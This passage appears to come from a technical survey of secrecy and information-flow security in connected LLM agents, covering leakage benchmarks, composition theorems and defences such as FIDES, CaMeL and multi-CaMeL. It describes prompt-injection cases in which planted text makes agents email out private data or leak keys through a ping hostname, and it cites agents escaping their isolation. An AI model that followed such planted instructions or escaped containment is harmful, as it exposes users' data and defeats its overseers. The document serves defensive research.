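| Collaborative consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B let the attacker obtain 68.9% of the secrets and completed 68.9% of the harmless tasks. Both rates were 65.9% for Gemini. Neither model seems to have distinguished dangerous combinations from harmless ones, and many of the secrets counted as "blocked" may have stayed hidden only because the task failed.

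Theory of mind stopped most of the leaks, but it lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success rates on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points. Collaborative consensus stopped slightly fewer leaks, but agents using it completed at least as many harmless tasks as they did with plain reasoning. Even the best combination of model and defence kept the secret hidden and completed the matching harmless task in only 61.8% of paired scenarios.

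The advantage of collaboration is less clear than the averages suggest. When both goals counted equally, self-voting did slightly better than consensus for Qwen, and the list and history did slightly better than consensus for GPT-5. With 119 scenarios, differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5 also did far better than the other two models with the simplest instructions, so newer models may need simpler defences.

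Every defence except plain reasoning depends on a list of dangerous combinations that somebody must write in advance. The person who sets up one agent may not know what information the others hold. In addition, a secret follows from the combined answers in every scenario by design, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The leak remains even if the agents never communicate. Anyone who received the same facts on three sheets of paper could draw the same conclusion. Communication is part of the solution here, because agents that share their records can notice what the attacker is collecting.

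A single agent can also cause this kind of leak. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that work with a company's private documents and search the public web. An observer who sees only the searches can sometimes infer private facts by combining them. Training the agents only to perform the task better made the leaks worse. *MosaicLeaks* proposes penalizing searches during training according to what they add to an observer's knowledge. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, finds that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak least.

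### Abilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, extends pooling from facts to abilities, proving that two agents can each lack a forbidden ability but have it together. The proof needs only two abilities, u₁ and u₂, and a rule that having both gives the forbidden ability f. For example, if one agent can read payroll records and another can send email outside the company, together they can email the payroll to an outsider, though neither can do so alone.

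Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians already knew that combining facts can have consequences that neither fact has alone, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine permissions. Spera's contribution is to apply these ideas to agents. In 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but they aren't necessarily dangerous, since booking a trip also involves them.

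If engineers know all the rules, they can check a group quickly. They start with all the agents' abilities and keep adding any ability whose requirements are met, until there are none left to add. The group is unsafe if f is among the results. Engineers can also recognize a minimal dangerous combination in polynomial time, by running the same check on the whole combination and again with each member removed. Spera claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which cannot be right unless P = NP. Listing all the minimal combinations can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

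### Does leakage double along a chain?

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider agents that work in a chain. Agent i receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁, some task data Dᵢ and its own secret Sᵢ, and produces

Oᵢ = Aᵢ(Oᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ, Sᵢ).

Suppose that each output reveals at most εᵢ about that agent's own secret, so that I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, and that the secrets are independent. They prove that the final output then satisfies

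I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) εᵢ.

In this bound, an agent's leakage is doubled once for each stage that follows it. With five agents that each leak 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage grows along the chain and that early agents matter most.

The bound is correct under their assumptions, but the doubling comes from the proof. A different order of steps gives a plain sum. Write S₍<N₎ for all the secrets except the last, and separate the last secret first:

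1. By the chain rule, I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₍<N₎ | S_N).
2. The first term is at most ε_N.
3. Earlier secrets can affect O_N only through O_N₋₁, so by the data-processing inequality the second term is at most I(O_N₋₁; S₍<N₎ | S_N).
4. The last secret is independent of everything before it, so this equals I(O_N₋₁; S₍<N₎), which is the total leakage of a chain with one agent fewer.

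Repeating these steps back to the first agent gives

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

Five agents that each leak 0.1 bits can therefore leak at most 0.5 bits through the final output. The argument needs no new assumptions, because Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also use steps 3 and 4 in their proof. But they separate the earliest secrets first, so they have to bound what each output reveals to someone who already knows all the earlier secrets. To do that, they add all the earlier leakage again at every stage.

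Suppose the first agent passes on its secret bit S₁, and the second outputs S₁ ⊕ S₂, the XOR of the two secrets. The first agent leaks one bit about its own secret and the second leaks nothing about its own. The doubling bound allows a total leak of two bits, but the final output is only one bit long, and the plain sum correctly gives one. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that early leaks matter more. Later agents can lose or blur what an early agent revealed, but they cannot add to it.

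### Where even the sum fails

The plain sum requires that earlier agents influence later ones only through the messages in the chain. Suppose two agents can both read a random key K in a shared memory. The first sends S₁ ⊕ K, and the second removes the key and prints S₁. Both local leaks are zero, because the first agent's message reveals nothing about S₁ and the second agent's output reveals nothing about S₂, but the final output reveals S₁ completely.

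This is the shared-key example again, and it also breaks the doubling bound. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri exclude it by assuming that earlier secrets reach later outputs only through the messages. However, their formula for an agent's output includes the task data Dᵢ, and real agents often share documents or memory that could carry such a key.

Both bounds also apply only to an observer who sees just the final output. Suppose the secrets are independent and the agents share nothing outside their messages. If the first agent sends a random bit r and the second sends r ⊕ S₂, neither message reveals anything by itself, but anyone who reads both in a log learns S₂.

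### What the chain experiments measured

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested chains of two to five small models from the Qwen and LLaMA families on medical, financial and privacy tasks. The secrets in the medical and financial tests were internal details such as private prompts and routing settings. They compared ordinary training with training that penalized each agent for revealing its secret. Mutual information between outputs and secrets is hard to compute for a language model, so they estimated it with a second neural network trained to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones.

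These are the results for LLaMA-7B on medical exam questions, with ordinary training first and penalized training second:

| Agents | Average estimated leakage per agent | Secrets an attacker failed to infer | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

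The penalty cut estimated leakage by almost 90% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by six percentage points. Results were similar for the other models and tasks. On the privacy tasks, an attacker inferred the secret from a two-agent chain of Qwen-2B models 61% of the time after ordinary training and 25% after penalized training.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri take the rise in leakage with longer chains as support for their theorem. But the theorem concerns what the final output reveals about all the secrets, while the table shows how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret, averaged over the chain. The attacker's success rate is also defined agent by agent. Testing each agent's output separately would have revealed these leaks. The average grows by about 0.2 or less for each added agent, which does not look like doubling.

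Each agent works on the previous one's output, but the experiment does not show that this interaction caused the increase. Longer chains added agents with new roles and secrets, and those agents may simply have leaked more. The fourth agent's job was to rewrite the text to remove private information, and the fifth checked that the result met privacy rules, yet average leakage rose when each joined.

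### Messages that users never see

Other studies look at what agents tell each other while they work. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that gave the user a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and business. The typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the task needs three of them. Any other private field that appears in a message counts as a leak, even if no outsider sees the message.

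Across 4,979 runs with five models, the final output leaked information in 43.2% of single-agent runs and 27.2% of multi-agent runs. Dividing the work therefore made the final output safer. But messages between agents leaked information in 68.8% of multi-agent runs, and 68.9% of multi-agent runs had a leak in the output, the messages or the shared memory.

El Yagoubi and colleagues report that checking only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but this figure is a share of all runs. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, and checking final outputs caught them in 27.2%. The check therefore missed about 60% of the runs that leaked.

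These leaks require interaction only in the sense that there must be a second agent to receive the message. They do not depend on a subtle effect of combining the agents, because the scheduling agent would fail a test by itself if the test included the messages it sends to other agents.

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) used 485 of these scenarios to test how the arrangement of agents affects where secrets go. They started with two agents, then added others that had no permission to see the protected information. The share of runs with a leak anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The share in which a secret reached an added agent was zero by definition with the original pair, and up to 52.2% with seven agents in a hierarchy.

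Adding agents did not always increase exposure. When every agent could message every other, a secret reached an added agent in 45.6% of runs with four agents and 44.7% with ten. The software connecting the agents affected leakage much more than their number did. With the same model and tasks, overall leakage was 43.4% in the AutoGen framework and 0.3% in Google's ADK, a difference that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

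How a framework passes on information may partly explain such differences. In AutoGen, a secret travels further only if each agent repeats it in its own message. In the seven-agent hierarchy, secrets reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when an added agent was directly connected to the source, but in 2.8% when every added agent was at least two steps away. In LangGraph, where agents share a common state, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%, so distance gave no protection.

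Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked 172,949 pairs of agents for pooling, where two agents' information together reveals a secret that neither had. An automated judge flagged 503 pairs, but manual checks rejected all of them. In 60, one agent already had the secret, and the other 443 contained no evidence of the true value.

This is compatible with the results of Patil and colleagues, who deliberately divided each secret among the agents. In this study, the secret was usually a single item, such as a diagnosis or an account number, that one agent held from the start and could forward. How often pooling occurs in practice depends on how an organization divides its data, which neither study measures.

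Because forwarding was the main problem, Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that checks who will receive a message before deciding what to remove. It reduced the share of unauthorized disclosures that remained from 96.7% to 29.3% while preserving 94.1% of permitted ones. Removing all detected sensitive information left a similar share, 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. Almost all the filter's failures involved secrets it did not recognize.

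### Agents that copy each other's indiscretion

An agent may also disclose more because of what other agents say. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a social network for AI agents. Each of the 2,533 agents knew private details about a fictional person, including their health, finances and employment. OpenAI models violated privacy at a rate of 45.3% in the social setting, compared with 19.95% on an earlier test that asked single questions.

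Those two figures come from different tests, so the gap may not be due to the other agents. Better evidence comes from discussions on the site, where agents were more likely to disclose something private after another agent had done so. The paper gives the increase as eightfold in its abstract and 5.1-fold in its introduction. The subject of the discussion could explain part of this increase, since several participants might mention health in a discussion about illness, and disclosure rates did vary about tenfold between communities.

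A controlled experiment comes closer to isolating the influence of other agents. Priyanshu and colleagues froze a copy of the site, added hostile posts at five levels of intensity and placed one agent at a time in it. Across seven models and 7,000 runs, leakage stayed above 37.8% even when the agents had explicit instructions to protect privacy. Because only one agent was active in each run, the experiment effectively tested a single component. Evaluators can therefore look for this kind of leak before connecting an agent to others, as long as the test includes the sort of messages other agents might send.

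## Nested and interacting AI systems certified one at a time

An evaluator who tests an agent before its owner connects it to others produces a component certificate. To apply the composition theorems to such a finding, one first has to match their terms to the parts of an agent system:

| In the theory | In a system of agents |
|---|---|
| Event | A message, a tool call or a tool's result |
| Trace | The complete log of one possible run |
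| High input | A confidential file, or a request from somebody cleared to see it |
| Low output | Anything the observer sees, such as a public reply or a web search |
| Component | One agent, with its model, prompt, memory and permissions |
| Hook-up | Agents that message each other and also deal with users, files or websites |
| Internal event | A message between agents that no user sees |

Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents and assembles their answers. Users see a single assistant, but the system is a hook-up with hidden internal messages. Even one agent with tools is a hook-up, because each tool call is an output of the agent and an input to the tool.

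If every agent satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI) and no two agents feed each other directly, the group also satisfies GNI. Agents that do feed each other directly need a stricter property, such as restrictiveness.

### Two assistants that count tickets

Suppose a company runs two assistants, one for billing and one for technical faults. Customers send confidential tickets to either one. Each assistant may forward tickets to the other or send it new follow-up tickets. As a check on its records, each counts every ticket it receives or sends. When the billing assistant signals the end of the day, each assistant posts on a public page whether its count was odd or even.

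These two assistants work like the two counting machines described earlier, so each passes when an evaluator tests it alone. If both open enough follow-up tickets at random, the evaluator measures zero or near-zero leakage from each.

Suppose three customers write to billing and two to faults, and four tickets pass between the assistants. Billing counts seven and posts *odd*, while faults counts six and posts *even*. As with the machines, the words differ exactly when the total number of messages from outside is odd. Here those messages are the customers' tickets, so an observer who knows about all the other customers' tickets can tell whether the last customer wrote.

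A stricter test of one assistant would find the problem by treating every ticket sent to or received from the other assistant as visible to the observer. An observer who knows how many tickets passed between the assistants can subtract them from the count and tell from the posted word whether the number of customer tickets was odd, so both assistants fail this test. Bauereiß and colleagues took a similar precaution by assuming that the attacker could see all communication between the nodes of their social network.

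### Boundaries inside boundaries

The evaluator can also test both assistants as one system. That test finds the leak, but the result covers only this pair. If the company later connects the pair to a third assistant, the evaluator has to check the larger system for leaks too.

Some writers describe an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that accounts for all statistical dependence between the inside and the outside. If X is the inside, E the outside and B the blanket, then I(X; E | B) = 0. People who apply the idea to biology often describe organisms as nested blankets, with cells inside organs and organs inside bodies.

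Blankets do combine in this way. Suppose B₁ separates the inside of one agent, X₁, from everything else, and B₂ does the same for X₂. By the chain rule,

I(X₁, X₂; E | B₁, B₂) = I(X₂; E | B₁, B₂) + I(X₁; E | X₂, B₁, B₂) = 0 + 0.

The two blankets therefore separate both agents from the outside world. However, a blanket includes everything that crosses the boundary without limiting how much crosses. If the assistants' tickets, signals and posted words are all in their blankets, the condition holds even though the posted words leak. An evaluator can use a well-defined boundary to decide where to look for leaks, but the boundary is not evidence of secrecy.

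### Feedback, shared parts and random sampling

Agents are normally connected in feedback loops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies the common pattern in which an orchestrator calls a subagent as if it were a tool and the subagent returns an answer. Every such link is a two-component loop, where GNI can fail. A relay between the two agents would restore GNI only if it could hold messages until after the next public event, which the orchestrator may be unable to produce while it waits for an answer.

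A summarizer that reports only to the orchestrator needs no secrecy proof, because it is a confined program in the sense of Brackin and colleagues. But it must accept every permitted message, and real agents sometimes refuse requests or run out of time.

Yang and colleagues note that agents that share models, prompts or sources of evidence can behave alike. A shared model doesn't by itself break the rule for adding leaks, because the model is a fixed part of the design and each agent can still sample its words independently. But a random value that both agents use, whether in a shared memory, a cache or a hidden prompt, does break the rule because it can act as the shared key. A shared model does weaken any argument that an attacker must defeat two agents separately, since a message that fools one will probably fool the other. Officials faced the same difficulty when two accredited computers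 ran the same operating system.

Shared infrastructure can also connect agents that nobody meant to connect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, other companies and several universities, cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

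A more basic problem is that random sampling can let an agent pass a possibilistic test such as GNI even if the agent prints the secret 999,999 times in a million. A language model normally assigns a nonzero probability to every possible next word. If the software samples from all of them, any reply can follow any secret, so every low view is compatible with every high input. Connecting such agents preserves the property, because every reply remains possible.

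Suppose the two ticket assistants are language models and each posts the wrong word once in a thousand days, independently of the other. The pair now satisfies GNI, but an observer who compares the words is still right 99.8% of the time and learns about 0.98 bits a day. If the company sets each model to always choose its most likely word, the pair may fail GNI again, although what the observer learns barely changes.

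A useful certificate for agents must therefore be quantitative. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, define a suitable standard. Take two runs whose inputs look the same to the observer, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of each result the observer can see. These may add up to less than one, because a run may never finish. The standard requires that some distribution ω, with a total of at most one, satisfies μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result. If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be identical. Otherwise,

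½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where q ranges over the results and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the runs never finish. If these are 2% and 4%, the two distributions can differ by at most 3%.

Proving this about a real agent is difficult. *PACE* (2026), which describes a way to restrict agents' tool calls, uses probabilistic noninterference as a yardstick but does not claim to achieve it. It points out that the same tool description or set of instructions can produce different behaviour in every context, and that no audit can list all the contexts.

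### Labels inside one agent

Researchers have therefore moved much of the security into ordinary software around the model. Their main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads. An agent that follows them may send private data to the attacker, and so act as a Trojan horse even if its developers were honest.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which attaches two labels to all the data an agent handles. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. For example,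 the agent may send an email only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

Reading one suspicious web page would make the agent's whole conversation untrusted and block many later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables that the main model can pass on without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can read a variable and answer questions about it in a fixed format, such as *yes* or *no*.

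FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that whenever two sets of data d₁ and d₂ have the same public values, g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too. Secrets therefore cannot enter public data along a given sequence of steps, but they may influence which steps the agent takes. For example, an agent might read a diagnosis and use it to choose which of two public services to contact. Even if the agent sends no data, its choice can reveal the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because noninterference would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also assumes a deterministic model and does not cover timing.

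A FIDES label can also record how much information a value can carry. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries at most one bit. But 20 such answers together can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so someone has to count them. Garby and colleagues note that the FIDES evaluation did not use this exception.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted data but has no tools and cannot change the program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records at every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

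Garby and colleagues found two ways around the records. In the first, a program sets a public variable to *true* and changes it to *false* only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

The other leak comes from running CaMeL's monitor inside an outer loop that retries failed attempts, because nothing tracks information in that loop. Whether the monitor blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret. Many security definitions tolerate one bit per run, but each retry can test something different about the secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

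To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that labels the conversation with the model as well as the data. They proved in the proof checker Lean that every program in the language meets their probabilistic standard, including agents that write and run new code. The proof also covers several agents running together inside LLMbda, because together they form a single program in the language. In a banking test, an agent they built this way resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

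### Labels between agents

The designs above protect data inside one agent or one program, but labels can disappear when data passes to a separate agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator to two subagents, one that could read a database and one that could send messages. CaMeL protected each of the three agents. They asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

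The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore trusted the planted instruction and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The property that failed is control-flow integrity. It requires trusted information alone to determine the agent's program, although untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches to follow. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of two or more such agents lacks this property whenever one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents can carry out a sufficiently wide range of requests. There are two cases:

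- If the agent with the tool has a subagent, a user can ask it to read the data and pass the result on as part of an instruction.
- If it is itself a subagent, its parent can ask it for the data and then call it again with an instruction based on the answer.

The first case needs no feedback, so it resembles the cascade problem in accredited networks more than the ticket example. In both the first case and the cascade problem, data crosses a boundary and the receiving system relies on a label that is no longer accurate. Each agent's guarantee assumed that its user's instructions were trustworthy, and connecting the agents made that assumption false. *CONTINUITY* (2026) applies the older method of assumptions and guarantees to this problem. Two controls compose safely only if the first control's guarantees satisfy the second's assumptions and any change to a label between them has an independently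 checked justification.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts. The planning model of the receiving agent sees the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output. Everything else travels in variables that keep their labels and that the planning model cannot read. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
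|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded. On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point.

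The guarantee for multi-CaMeL covers groups of agents arranged as a tree, in which each subagent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave cycles, shared memory and direct messages between peers to later work. Multi-CaMeL does not provide noninterference, because it inherits the leak through skipped branches and lets untrusted data choose among planned actions, and an observer may notice the choice.

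*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a single monitor for an agent and all the temporary copies it starts. Each copy begins with its parent's labels, because a copy with a clean label could release secrets the parent had already read. A copy can inspect a suspicious page and return only a value from a fixed list, such as the severity of a reported fault. A malicious page can still make the copy choose the wrong severity, so somebody has to decide whether to trust the answer. A shared log records the actions of the parent and its copies, so an agent cannot evade a rule against paying twice by having a copy make the second payment.

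APPA stopped every attack in 1,320 test runs, but Kravchenko and colleagues state that their guarantee is not general noninterference and does not cover timing channels. One monitor covers the whole group, so APPA does not need to combine certificates. Companies whose agents run on separate systems do not have this option.

An agent that stores results also interacts with its own later runs. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that saves a forged invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user mentions "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA keeps the original labels on everything it stores. In a test with several requests in a row, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded. However, enforcing the labels cut the share of single-request tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on information from outside.

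Permissions raise the same difficulty as labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to another service, so each boundary needs its own decision. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that approving each action separately does not ensure that the actions together comply with a policy.

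### What a certificate would have to state

For a buyer to draw conclusions about a connected system, a certificate for one agent would need at least four entries:

| Entry | What it specifies | Example for the billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The secrets, the observer, and everything the observer can see, including timing | Hides whether a customer wrote from readers of the public page |
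| Permitted connections | Who may send instructions or data, and which replies may come back | Only a partner that can still change its count after the closing signal |
| Shared resources | Models, prompts, memory, accounts and sources of randomness | No randomness in common with the fault assistant |
| Leakage budget | The most that each run, and all runs together, may reveal | One bit a day through the posted word |

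It would also have to state the version and configuration tested, as a Common Criteria certificate does, because a new model or prompt can change every entry.

The leakage budget is the hardest entry to justify. One kind of bound adds up safely whatever the agents share. If agent i can show the observer at most 2^kᵢ different things, then

I(X; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ k₁ + … + kₙ.

The outputs cannot reveal more information about the secret X than they contain. For the ticket assistants, this limits the leak to two bits a day, one for each word. The true leak is one bit, which is within the bound. Adding the measured leaks gives zero, which is too low. Calculating the bound does not require knowing how the models work, but it does require counting everything the observer can see, including whether and when a message appears.

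Fixed formats such as those in FIDES and APPA make this kind of budget practical for short answers. The budget is useless for free text, since a single paragraph can carry thousands of bits. Differential privacy could provide a limit for free text, with each agent's messages to other agents counted as part of its output. The privacy budgets would then add up even when agents exchange many messages, if the agents have no hidden channel and use separate randomness. But this limit must hold for every possible input, and tests can check only some of them.

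Even when none of 949 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%, according to the 95% confidence intervals that Peters-Gill and colleagues report. The interval applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who knows the defence may find more effective ones.

### What outside evaluators examine

Published descriptions of outside evaluations mostly concern one model or one kind of risk. OpenAI describes giving outside teams early versions of its models to assess particular capabilities. For GPT-5, these included long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with other recent OpenAI models. Neither description mentions testing whether separately approved agents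 leak information when they are connected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on the dangers of automating AI research in an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026). Its work has also moved closer to evaluating whole systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether those agents might act against their developers' intentions, which is a different question from whether secrets stay secret when agents interact.

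Academic researchers test groups of agents more often, but few isolate the effect of the connection. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of agent groups. Twenty-one studied failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of those compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six studied failures that have no single-agent version. For these, isolating the effect of the connection requires keeping the group and changing the link under study, which only 12 of the works did. In 42 of the 44 works, the group's membership was fixed, so the results provide little evidence about systems that add agents as they run.

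### Whether single agents are the more urgent problem

Concern about connected agents is arguably premature, because single agents already leak so much. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, single agents leaked private information in their final output more often than groups of agents did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and finds a failure to control information flow in every one. In the multi-CaMeL experiment, protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, leaving only 0.2 percentage points that required a defence designed for groups.

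This is a good reason to secure single agents first. A company with a limited budget would have gained far more from ordinary CaMeL than from the extension. Some attacks on groups of agents also fail once each agent is secure. In one such attack, public data causes a database agent to read private records. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked it in all five trials by protecting the agents individually.

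The same experiment shows why securing each agent separately is not enough to certify a system of connected agents. About nine of 4,745 attacks (0.2%) succeeded against individually protected agents, and all of them crossed a boundary between agents. The attacks came from a fixed set that researchers originally wrote for single agents, so this rate is a poor guide to what an attacker targeting the boundary could achieve. Stronger models already resist many of the older attacks on their own, as GPT-5.5 did in this test, so connections account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

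The two problems are also less distinct than the objection implies. One of the 11 attacks used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out. It did not need approval to run *ping*, which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Ping* first looks up the computer's name on the internet, and a hidden instruction made the agent put secret keys into that name. Only one agent was involved, but the keys escaped through its connection to a tool that the agent's designers had considered harmless.
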